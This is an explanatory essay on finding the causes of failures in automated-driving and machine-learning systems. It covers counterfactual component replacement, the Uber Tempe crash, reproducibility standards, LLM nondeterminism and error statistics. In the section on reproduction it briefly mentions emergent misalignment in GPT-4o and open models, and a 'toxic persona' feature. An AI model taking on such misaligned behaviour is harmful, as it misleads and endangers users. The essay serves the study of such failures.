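*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, by Ziwen Wan and colleagues, describes a program that makes these replacements in a simulator. The simulator has the true position and future path of every object, so it can replace a component's output with the correct one. Ideal perception is the true list of objects, ideal prediction is their true future paths, and ideal localisation is the car's true position. For ideal control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory.

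The program starts from a scenario in which the car breaks a rule, for example by hitting something, speeding or failing to reach its destination. It then works as follows:

1. It reruns the scenario with ideal outputs for every component except planning. If the car still breaks the rule, the program reports planning as the cause, since planning had correct information and the car followed the plan exactly.
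2. If the car no longer breaks the rule, planning can handle the scenario, and the program rules it out. It then replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, and reports the first one whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. It searches that component's messages for the one that developers should look at first.

Planning needs separate treatment because nobody has an ideal planner to substitute for the one being tested. The simulator can supply a pedestrian's position, but not the best way to drive past her. Wan and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to find the best plan in the time a car has, and they add that anyone with a flawless planner wouldn't need to debug planners.

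The third step also depends on the component. For perception, prediction, control and localisation, the program looks for the last moment at which correct outputs would still have prevented the violation. It first reruns the scenario with ideal outputs from the halfway point onwards. If that prevents the violation, it tries a later starting point; otherwise, it tries an earlier one. Each component sends at least ten messages a second, so a two-minute test produces at least 1,200. Because each rerun halves the range, about 11 are enough to search 1,200 messages. For planning, the program looks for the first plan that itself breaks a rule, because once the car is too close to stop, every plan is bad.

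### Results on known faults

Wan and colleagues tested the program on Apollo with eight real bugs, and it identified the right component and the right message each time. They also inserted faults into the messages of all five components. The program found the right component every time and missed the right message once, for an overall success rate of more than 98%. The program took about 20 minutes at most, whereas an experienced member of the team could spend half a day or more on a single recorded drive.

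These results are good, but the evaluation was rather easy. Seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, so someone who always answered "planning" would have named the right component in 88% of cases. Somebody had also already found all eight. The team searched 9,711 merged code changes for bugs that caused driving violations and could reconstruct only six, then added two from earlier research. Each inserted fault was in the output of a single component, which is exactly what the test replaces. The results therefore show that the program works when one component is at fault, but they don't measure how often real failures are like that.

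Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single faulty component, and they argue that the assumption is usually safe. Some automated cars drive 18,000 miles between human takeovers. If a given fault appears less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent faults should coincide in the same mile less than once in 324 million miles. But faults needn't be independent, since heavy rain can blur a camera and make the road slippery at the same time. An error also doesn't have to be rare to contribute to a crash, and perception is slightly wrong nearly all the time.

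Another difficulty in the second step is that a rerun with ideal prediction can prevent a collision even when the original prediction component worked correctly. The ideal predictions come from the simulator and don't depend on what perception reported, so if perception misses a pedestrian, they will still include her path, and the car may avoid her. The program partly avoids this problem by testing perception first, but that order means it will always report perception as the cause when replacing either component would have prevented the collision.

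### A planner that works only with perfect input

The first step can rule out the planner too easily. Suppose the planner passes parked cars with a gap of 30 centimetres. Perception can misplace those cars by 40 centimetres, and its requirements allow an error of 50. The car then scrapes a parked van. With ideal inputs, the car misses the van by 30 centimetres, so the program rules out planning. With ideal perception, the car misses the van again, so the program reports perception as the cause. But perception met its requirements, and the planner left a gap too small for the errors its designers should have expected.

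The engineer can check for this by giving the planner realistic inputs instead of perfect ones. She measures the usual perception errors on uneventful drives, adds similar errors to the true positions in realistic sequences, and reruns the scenario a hundred times. If the car often hits the van, the planner can't handle ordinary perception errors. If the car hits the van only when the planner receives the messages from the day of the accident, something was unusual about perception that day.

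### Changing the surroundings or the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also uses a simulator, but it changes the surroundings and the car's settings and leaves the car's components in place. The program first looks for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, such as moving a truck slightly. This identifies the trigger and produces an uneventful drive that is otherwise very similar. The program then compares the messages from the two drives to find the component where they first diverge in a way that affects the car's controls. Finally, it looks for the smallest change to that component's settings that prevents the accident in the original scene. The program needs to narrow the search to one component because Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours.

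The researchers applied this to 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten of the types. In one type, Apollo treated a car moving at 0.98 metres per second as stationary because a setting classified anything slower than 0.99 as still. Lowering the setting to 0.5 prevented the collision. This explanation is very clear, because developers can also use it to identify which other cars are at risk.

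In another of their examples, similar to the braking case, a research system called LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. One of its networks estimates the probability that the car should brake, for instance for a red light, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck raised the estimate to around 0.2. Removing the truck prevented the stop, and so did raising the threshold.

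It is less obvious that the threshold was the cause. The network shouldn't have given a truck a probability of 0.2, and a higher threshold only hides that mistake. In a related case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different road, and the program raised the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, a car would presumably drive through a red light if the network was only 80% sure of it. Feng and colleagues checked their new settings on 200 further drives, and the cars completed more of their journeys than before. But these drives were slight variations on the original accidents, so they may not have included red lights that the new setting would miss. The researchers say that a person still has to work out why a setting led to an accident, and that their program can help adjust settings but not fix them.

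*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that analyzes an accident from its recording, without reruns. It discards the uneventful parts, then checks the remaining moments against rules drawn from California's driving handbook and traffic laws. Since the recording continues up to the crash, the program can compare each prediction with what the other vehicle did next. If the prediction was right, it checks the driving decision, then the planned speed, and lastly whether the car followed its plan.

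The program found causes for 103 of 110 simulated accidents, averaging more than two and a half for each. The 264 causes were 51 wrong predictions of another vehicle's path, 26 cases where the software wrongly ignored a vehicle, 17 bad driving decisions, 67 bad speed plans and 103 cases of the car not following its plan, usually because it skidded. All the accidents happened in simulated rain or snow, so skidding appears in every one and can't explain why some drives ended in a crash and others didn't.

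Sun and colleagues also inserted known faults into Apollo and recorded 1,206 more accidents. The program identified the right cause in 96% of accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults. The researchers treated a problem that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause. This suits faults that are always on, but a brief error at the wrong moment can matter more than a long one that the car could have recovered from. The five kinds of cause also don't include perception errors, so the program would have to classify a phantom object as something else.

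We can't rank the three programs by their scores, because the researchers tested them on different accidents and defined success differently. But Wan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both studied a failure in which Apollo stops for two obstacles although there is room to drive between them, and both traced it to the setting for side clearance. In doing so, Wan and colleagues narrowed the code to inspect from 400,000 lines to 53. A recording alone is the weakest basis for finding causes, because it can't show what would have happened if something had been different, but it may be all that an investigator has.

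### When several repairs would each be enough

Suppose an automated car hits a cyclist in a simulated scenario. The engineer reruns the scenario 100 times, since the result varies from run to run, and gets 40 collisions. She then reruns it 100 times with each of three changes:

| Change | Collisions in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Ideal perception | 2 |
| Ideal prediction | 5 |
| A more cautious planner | 3 |

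Perception seems to account for 38 of the 40 collisions, prediction for 35 and planning for 37. These counts overlap because most of the collisions happen only when all three components go wrong together, so correcting any one of them prevents the collision. Perception underestimates how far the cyclist is swerving, prediction uses that estimate to project a path that is too straight, and the planner leaves a gap wide enough only for that path.

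The engineer can't single out perception just because 2 is the lowest number, since differences this small could easily be chance in 100 reruns. To name a single root cause, she has to rely partly on other criteria, such as which component failed to meet its own requirements, which repair would prevent other kinds of accident, or which repair would do the least harm elsewhere. A more cautious planner, for example, may brake more often for cyclists who are riding straight.

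Ease of repair is also a good reason to choose which part to fix, but the three results aren't comparable on that basis. The cautious planner exists and could be in the car next month, whereas nobody can install ideal perception. The engineer should test a perception improvement she could make. If halving perception's errors still leaves 25 collisions, the planner is the better repair, even though ideal perception did slightly better in the test.

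This is only partly a matter of choice. If 41 collisions remain even with ideal localisation, she has good reason to stop investigating localisation, whatever her priorities are.

Replacing one component at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose localisation places the car half a metre too far to the right, so the car steers left, and worn steering pulls it another half metre to the left. If either error alone is enough to make the car scrape a barrier, correcting just one won't prevent the scrape, and the engineer may conclude that neither matters. She would have to replace both components together. Four replaceable components form only six pairs, so testing every pair in a simulator is practical.

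### The Uber collision in Tempe

The best-documented crash to which several components contributed is the first in which an automated car killed a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

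The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the system's record of the last seconds before the crash. The classifications come first from radar and then from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
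| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian in good time, but each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, as if she had just appeared. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

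*Blind Spot*, a short account of the accident, reports that 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to steer around what it took for a stationary object, then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently unnecessarily.

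The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that she looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

Accounts of the accident differ in ways that affect the diagnosis. Wan and colleagues, who use it as their main example, say the car first detected the victim 5.2 seconds before impact, but that was when lidar detected her, and radar had done so 0.4 seconds earlier. Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the classifications, whereas the NTSB found that the system never classified her as one. A reader of the Smart Cities Dive account might wonder why the car didn't stop for a pedestrian it had recognised. *Blind Spot* says that Uber had disabled emergency braking. More accurately, Uber's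 system delayed and limited its own braking, and Volvo's separate emergency braking was switched off.

We can estimate when a correct prediction would have come too late. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second. In normal operation, Uber's system let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at 45 mph. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could therefore have prevented the collision if braking had started almost at once. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 23 metres away and would have needed to brake immediately at more than 8 metres per second squared, which was more than the system allowed.

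Replacing the components in a simulation would probably give a result like the cyclist example's. With ideal perception, the system would have classified the woman as a pedestrian throughout and kept her earlier positions, so it could have predicted that she was crossing. Ideal prediction would have supplied her path regardless of the classification. A more cautious planner might have slowed for an unidentified object in the next lane whose classification kept changing. Wan and colleagues' program would most likely report perception as the cause, because it tests perception before prediction. But an engineer could just as well blame the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions. That rule was part of the design, and the system reported no faults during the trip, so this was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

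The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than any of these. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Its choice makes sense for that purpose, because a test system is bound to make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. But someone repairing the software would need to know what went wrong in it.

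Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is a kind of counterfactual test, but it comes from the company itself. Uber had also changed many things at once, including how the system used an object's earlier positions, so we can't tell from the result which change would have saved her.

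### Two recent recalls

Official documents on more recent failures tend to be less detailed. Zoox blamed an overconfident prediction for its robotaxi's collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. The planner may also have contributed, because it chose a path that was safe only if the other vehicle kept moving. To find out, Zoox could rerun the scenario with the original prediction and a planner that allows for less likely futures. If that also prevents the collision, Zoox could repair the system by improving either the prediction or the planner.

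After another robotaxi drove into heavy smoke in June 2026, Zoox reported only that its software may fail to "detect and respond to" such smoke. That could describe two different failures. Perception may have had no way to represent smoke, or it may have passed the smoke to a planner that had no suitable response. An engineer could tell these apart by adding the smoke to the planner's input as an area to avoid. If the car then stopped in time, the planner can handle smoke when its input includes it.

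### When one network replaces the components

All of these tests rely on messages between components in a known format. If a single network turns camera images into a trajectory, there is no object list to replace with the true one. ROCAS can still find the object that triggered an accident in such a system, because this only requires changing the scene, but Feng and colleagues say it can't identify a responsible component or setting.

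In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to diagnose and repair networks of this kind. They asked experts to describe why a network's plans led to collisions, then used a language model to extract keywords from the descriptions and group them into categories. For each new failure, a model that can interpret images is given the scene with the network's outputs drawn on it, chooses a category and writes a description of the cause. Their system then generates artificial driving videos of similar situations and trains the network on them.

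The repair seems to work. The researchers report that it corrected 62.5% of the failures in a public collection of recorded drives and reduced the collision rate by 39%. In a larger private collection, the figures were 49.8% and 27%. Part of the benefit comes from choosing videos to suit the failures. In the public collection, the average collision rate was 0.19% when the diagnosis guided the choice of generated videos and 0.31% when it didn't.

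This doesn't establish that the diagnoses are right. A category such as bad weather describes the scene, and the network drove through plenty of other bad weather without a collision. The measure of accuracy is how closely the written explanations match those of the experts, who didn't test theirs by changing anything. For one collision in the rain, the explanations mention a slippery road. But Ma and colleagues count a collision whenever the network's planned path comes too close to another road user's position. Tyre grip doesn't affect that result, so a slippery road can't be the reason, although poor visibility could be.

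Training on similar scenes could help even if the stated cause were wrong. Ma and colleagues could test the diagnoses by giving some failures the wrong category while still training on equally similar scenes. If the network improved just as much, the categories would be useful for choosing training data but wouldn't identify causes.

Some single networks output a readable list of objects and predicted paths along with the trajectory, and CorrectAD uses these outputs in its diagnosis. These lists and paths are less informative than messages between components, because the trajectory may not depend on them. The network could list every object correctly and still plan from some other pattern in its internal numbers. To check, an engineer would have to change those numbers and see whether the trajectory changed. OpenAI's researchers used the same kind of test on the "toxic persona" feature.

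If the car in the braking case had used a single network, its engineer could still have edited the road sign's shadow out of the recording to see whether the braking stopped. But she couldn't have checked an object list to find out whether the network had mistaken the shadow for an obstacle or had learned to brake for shadows.

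## What it takes to reproduce a failure

Suppose the engineer in the braking case edits the road sign's shadow out of the recording and the braking stops. This is evidence that the shadow caused the braking only if the unedited recording still makes the software brake, because otherwise the braking might have stopped without the edit. She therefore has to reproduce the failure before she can test explanations of it. "Reproduce" can mean anything from getting exactly the same output again to seeing the same kind of failure in a system that somebody else built.

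### Four standards

Exact repetition means running the same software on the same input and getting the same output, down to the last digit. It makes an investigation much easier because, when an engineer changes one thing, any difference in the output must come from that change.

To replay a failure, an engineer feeds the recording of the event back into the software and checks whether the failure happens again. If a self-driving car braked for a phantom object, the replay reproduces the failure when the object reappears and the planner brakes for it, even if the numbers differ slightly. But a replay is valid only while the car behaves as it originally did. If a repaired planner doesn't brake, the car will soon be further down the road than the recording shows, and from then on the engineer needs a simulator.

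To reproduce a failure statistically, a team must show that it recurs at a measurable rate under stated conditions, for example thirty phantom objects in a thousand images with hard-edged shadows. Independent replication requires another team to find the same failure in its own build, with different code, weights or hardware.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing, calls a result repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, and reproducible if another team gets it with the original setup. A result is replicable if another team gets it with its own setup, which is also called independent replication. The ACM swapped the terms "reproducible" and "replicable" in 2020, so some older papers use them the other way round. The terms describe who ran the test and with what, but not how closely the results must match. If the engineer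 replays her own recording and the software brakes again, the failure is repeatable. If she sends the recording and the software to a regulator and the software brakes there too, the failure is also reproducible.

Which standard she needs depends on what she wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|
| The failure happened | The original recording |
| A particular thing caused it | Replays with and without that thing, or failure rates with and without it if replays vary |
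| A repair worked | A failure rate clearly below the old one, under the conditions that used to cause failures |
| It is a new phenomenon | Independent replication |

Reproducing a failure is a poor substitute for a recording of the original, because showing that a system can fail in some way doesn't show that it did so on a particular day. Replaying saved images through a repaired system is weak evidence that the repair works, because it tests only those images. A failure seen in only one build may be due to a bug in that build. Emergent misalignment, for example, became much more convincing as a general phenomenon once other teams had produced it in open models as well as in GPT-4o.

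### Why identical requests get different answers

Language models often don't repeat an output exactly when given the same input, even at temperature zero, where they should always choose the most probable token. The usual explanation was a combination of rounding and parallel execution.

Computers store a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A graphics processor, or GPU, does many calculations in parallel on separate cores. According to the usual explanation, it adds their results in whatever order the cores finish, and that order changes from run to run.

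Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that rounding helps explain why a language model's output can vary between identical runs, but that the order in which GPU cores finish usually does not. Horace He and his colleagues multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model typically uses none of them when it generates text.

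The order of additions changes with the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The server's software divides up the additions in a way that is fast for a batch of that size. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. In one test, researchers got a different result when they multiplied a row of numbers alone than when they multiplied it along with 2,047 others, although each calculation gave the same result every time. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

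To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then switched to code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

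Adding in a fixed order would stop the variation under either explanation, so the last result alone doesn't refute the older one. The repeated multiplication and the absence of operations that depend on which core finishes first are better evidence against it. The fixed order is also slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new code took 42 seconds to do what the standard code did in 26, so companies have a reason not to use it.

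A user who resends a request that got a bad answer is giving the server a different input, because the other users' requests in the batch have changed. To repeat the calculation exactly, an engineer would have to know the original batch size or use code whose results don't depend on it.

Exact repetition can also hide a failure. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but suppose the rarer answer had been a dangerous error. With the fixed-order code, the model would give that answer either every time or never. An engineer who ran the prompt 1,000 times and always got the safe answer would have learned no more than she would from one run. She would learn more by varying the wording slightly or by checking how close the two answers were in probability.

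### How many runs are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in 0.8% of runs, like the rarer birthplace. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them all miss it is (1 − 0.008)ⁿ. For 100 runs this is about 45%, so an engineer who stops there has nearly an even chance of never seeing the failure. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.992 ≈ 373 runs.

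She needs as many runs to test a repair. If the repaired system runs 373 times without failing, she can reject the old failure rate of 0.8%, because a system that still had that rate would pass the test only 5% of the time. She can't conclude that the failure is gone, because a repair that only halved the rate would pass 22% of the time. If she wants the test to allow for one failure, she needs about 590 runs.

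By the rule of three, if *n* independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 arises because the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is roughly e^(−*pn*) for a small failure rate *p*, and this falls to 0.05 when *pn* is about 3. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% at that confidence level.

The old rate is uncertain too, because eight failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.35% to 1.6%. If the true rate was at the bottom of that range, she would need about 850 runs without a failure to reject it.

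The arithmetic also applies only if the runs take place under conditions like those in which the failure occurred. If she sends all 373 requests at night, when the server is quiet, she may test only small batches. The same problem arises with the weeks without braking on the country road. Suppose the car drove the road 300 times in those weeks. By the rule of three, it brakes needlessly on fewer than 1% of drives there. But if the shadow explanation is right, only drives on clear afternoons, with the sign's shadow across the lane, count. If there were 30 of those, the car could still brake needlessly on nearly one in ten drives under those conditions.

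### How often people reproduce deep-learning bugs

Published success rates for reproducing bugs in deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) range from 3% to 90%. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2024) reports reproducing 148 of 165 bugs, and contrasts this with an earlier finding that only 3% of such bugs were reproducible.

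The 3% comes from *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), which collected bugs for testing debugging tools. It checked 1,777 bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub and 1,296 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and kept 62 and 38 respectively. Some of the rest were hard to reproduce because they lacked the necessary data or didn't say which versions of other software they needed. But the paper also excluded reports that used an old version of Python, weren't written in English or had nothing to do with machine learning. The 3% is therefore the share of reports that suited the collection, not a success rate for reproducing bugs.

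Shah and colleagues started with much easier cases. They used Stack Overflow posts that contained code and had an accepted answer, so somebody had probably understood the problem already. They drew their sample from 668 bugs, which also included the 100 from the 2022 collection. Almost none of the posted code showed the bug on its own, so they filled the gaps, for example by generating data or reconstructing a network from its description. If a bug caused an error message, they had to get the same message. If it only made the model perform badly, they ran the program with five random seeds and accepted an average within 5% of the reported figure.

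Filling in details missing from a failure report is reasonable when the aim is to repair the program, but it weakens any claim about the original cause. A network can end up at 10% accuracy for many reasons, so someone who invents the missing data may reproduce that figure through a different cause. A matching error message is better evidence because it usually points to a particular operation.

Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, were much stricter. They examined 490 bugs from five collections and found 305 suitable for study. They required the faulty code, the repair and the training data to match the original report, and the data to be realistic. Only 47 bugs met all these conditions. They dropped the two conditions on data for a collection of tensor-shape errors (tensors are the arrays of numbers that networks process), which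 gave them 90 bugs to try. They reproduced 49, of which 46 behaved consistently over 20 runs.

They also set a stricter test than the return of the symptom. If a bug made a model perform badly, the worst of 20 runs of the repaired program had to be at least as good as the best of 20 runs of the faulty one, and the improvement had to be statistically significant. This explains much of the difference from the other studies. They tried 29 bugs from the 2022 collection, whose makers had selected them for being reproducible, and reproduced 12. Of the other 17, two needed software that they couldn't install and four stopped with errors. In two cases the repair made performance worse, and in nine it made no statistically significant difference.

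Of the 46 stable bugs, 29 came from the collection of tensor errors, and a tensor with the wrong shape tends to stop a program every time. The 46 bugs therefore aren't good evidence that deep-learning failures are usually stable once someone has reproduced them.

None of these figures measures how often engineers can reproduce an unexplained failure on the road. Most of the bugs were mistakes in programs that build and train models, and someone had usually proposed a repair. Engineers probably reproduce unexplained failures in deployed systems less often, because they have no known repair to compare against and the recording may be incomplete.

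### Unstable driving simulators

When the original road conditions aren't available, a simulator can replace them, but only if it behaves the same way each time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) examined CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Repeated tests with the same starting conditions and the same sequence of events gave significantly different results.

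Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without being changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failed test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. They attributed this partly to bugs in the simulator and its rendering engine. The 2022 researchers removed the flaky tests from their dataset. An engineer investigating a rare failure should keep them, because they may be the tests in which it occurs.

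The variation may come from outside the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes software that assigns lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but the software searches for good assignments partly at random, so the same test can end differently. *SensoDat* (2024) adds that the fault may lie only in the code that runs the test. With a simulated car, an engineer can replace the driving software with a script that gives the same steering and speed commands every time. If the car still takes different paths, at least some of the variation comes from elsewhere.

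When identical reruns of a simulation can give different results, replacing a component may seem to fix a failure that the component didn't cause. One simulated accident happened in 40 of 100 unchanged reruns. If the engineer reruns it once with ideal perception, there is a 60% chance of no collision even if perception had nothing to do with the accident. She needs six reruns in a row without a collision before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, since the probability of six by chance is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%.

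The same problem affects delta debugging, a method that removes parts of a failing test to find the smallest version that still fails. If the engineer removes a parked car from the scene and the test passes by chance, the method treats the car as necessary and keeps it, so her explanation includes an irrelevant detail.

Repeating a test in a second simulator comes closer to independent replication than rerunning it in the first, because one simulator's bugs are less likely to appear in the other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) expects results to be more reliable when two simulators agree. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. For example, if realistic shadows cause a driving system to detect a phantom object, a simulator that doesn't draw them will miss the failure.

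### What the logs must hold

*Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* names data and software versions as the factors that most influence whether a bug can be reproduced, and Shah and colleagues also used settings and training logs. Version numbers alone may not be enough after a few years. Jahangirova and colleagues failed to reproduce 19 of their 90 bugs because of version problems, in some cases because they could no longer install the old software. A company that may have to investigate an old failure should therefore keep a working copy of the whole software environment.

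To replay the braking, the engineer needs the sensor data from several seconds before it, the messages between components, and the exact weights, settings and map the car was using. She also needs to know when each message arrived. If an object list reached the planner a tenth of a second late, the car may not brake in a replay that delivers the list on time.

Fixing a program's random seed isn't enough to reproduce its timing, because the seed doesn't determine the order in which the program's parallel parts run. *On Determinism of Game Engines* compares reproducing timing to what rr does, a debugging tool developed at Mozilla to catch tests that failed rarely and unpredictably. Such a tool has to control every source of variation, including randomness and scheduling.

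For a language model, the log should contain the full prompt, including any instructions hidden from the user, along with the sampling settings and the versions of the model and its software. Exact repetition on ordinary servers also requires recording the hardware, the batch size and how the server divided up the request. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists load balancing and quantization (using less precise numbers to save computing power) as further sources of variation on companies' servers. Outside users usually have no record of any of this, so they often have to settle for statistical reproduction.

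Storing everything a car records takes a lot of space. One camera with two million pixels, recording ten uncompressed colour images a second, produces about 216 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this but changes some pixel values, so a phantom object that barely passed the confidence threshold may not be detected when the recording is replayed. A practical compromise is to store recent data temporarily and save it permanently when something unusual happens. The rule for saving must be broad enough to cover failures nobody has anticipated. The car reported no error when it braked, so a rule that saved data only after error messages would have kept nothing. Saving the previous 30 seconds after any hard braking would have kept the evidence.

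### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Some failures happen on every run, so one rerun is enough to reproduce them, while others need hundreds. Several studies from 2026 try to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. Suppose an obstacle is 50 metres away. A model that always estimates 45 metres has a squared error of 25, all from bias. A model that estimates 45 metres half the time and 55 metres the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they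 use a similar measure based on the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Researchers tested several language models on science questions, programming tasks and other problems, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were inconsistent. Harder questions take longer and could have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were still more inconsistent, though about as accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. All the models date from 2025, so the shares may differ for current ones.

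Averaging several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged, so an engineer can test an error by averaging 20 attempts. If the wrong answer disappears, the error came mostly from variance, and a single rerun would often have failed to reproduce it.

But an inconsistent error may still have a findable cause. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples before the question from one attempt to the next, so some of the variance may be a regular response to different examples. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variation in correctness into the difficulty of the question, sensitivity to wording and variation between identical runs. It assumes that variation between identical runs is negligible when the model's choice of words is nearly deterministic. The 80 texts about Feynman show that such a model's wording can still vary a good deal, but they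 don't show that its correctness would. The assumption may hold for short answers, but it would need checking.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation in results to repeating a run. This need not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measure something different. If a model gets question 5 right and question 9 wrong on one run, and the reverse on the next, its total score is unchanged, so an analysis of whole runs would find no effect of repetition. *ReasonBENCH* leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and some of that may consist of changes like these.

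Whether an error is consistent also affects what engineers should repair. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and finds that the same model can succeed on one run and fail on another. It suggests that chance choices sometimes lead an agent away from a workable approach, and that the further it drifts, the less likely it is to recover. These failures call for tighter control of how the agent works, whereas tasks it always fails may need a better model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* reports that, with one of three models, only seven tasks had mixed results over three runs, and concludes that most of the remaining failures were deterministic. Three runs are too few to show that failure on any single task is deterministic, since an agent that fails a task 80% of the time will fail all three runs about half the time.

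An unstable result may also come from how an agent's run ends. *ARIA* (2026) uses a language model to test the screens and menus in cars. When the researchers ran six tests five times each, three gave the same outcome every time, while tests with many steps varied more. In the tests that varied, some runs ended in an error before reaching a verdict on whether the car's software worked, but no two runs of the same test reached opposite verdicts. Five identical outcomes are weak evidence of stability, since a test that went wrong on 45% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of going right five times in a row.

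*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates runs in which an agent makes no genuine attempt, for example because it uses the wrong specialist model, from variation among genuine attempts. Excluding the runs with no genuine attempt can bias the estimate, so the paper reports estimates with and without them. The separation helps investigators because the two kinds of run probably have different causes, which an average over both could hide.

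### When nobody can reproduce the failure

An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a failure doesn't show that the failure never happened or that the fault has gone away. If a recording of the failure exists, there is no reason to doubt that it happened. Anthropic sensibly undid a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on that model.

The value of an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a failure, like that of an unsuccessful search for its cause, depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed. A hundred clean runs are hardly any evidence against a failure rate of 0.8%, but they are strong evidence against a rate of 10%, which would almost certainly have produced at least one failure. That evidence applies only to the conditions the engineer tested.

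An unsuccessful replay can be more informative than an unsuccessful rerun on the road. Suppose the engineer has the original, uncompressed camera images and the exact perception software. She runs the software on the images a thousand times and the phantom object never appears, although the saved object list contains it. The shadow and the model's weights can't be the whole explanation, because the replay included both. Something missing from the recording must have contributed, such as the timing of the messages or a corrupted bit in memory. Both are known mechanisms, so the result doesn't make the braking an anomaly, but she now has reason to stop testing shadows and check the clocks and the hardware.

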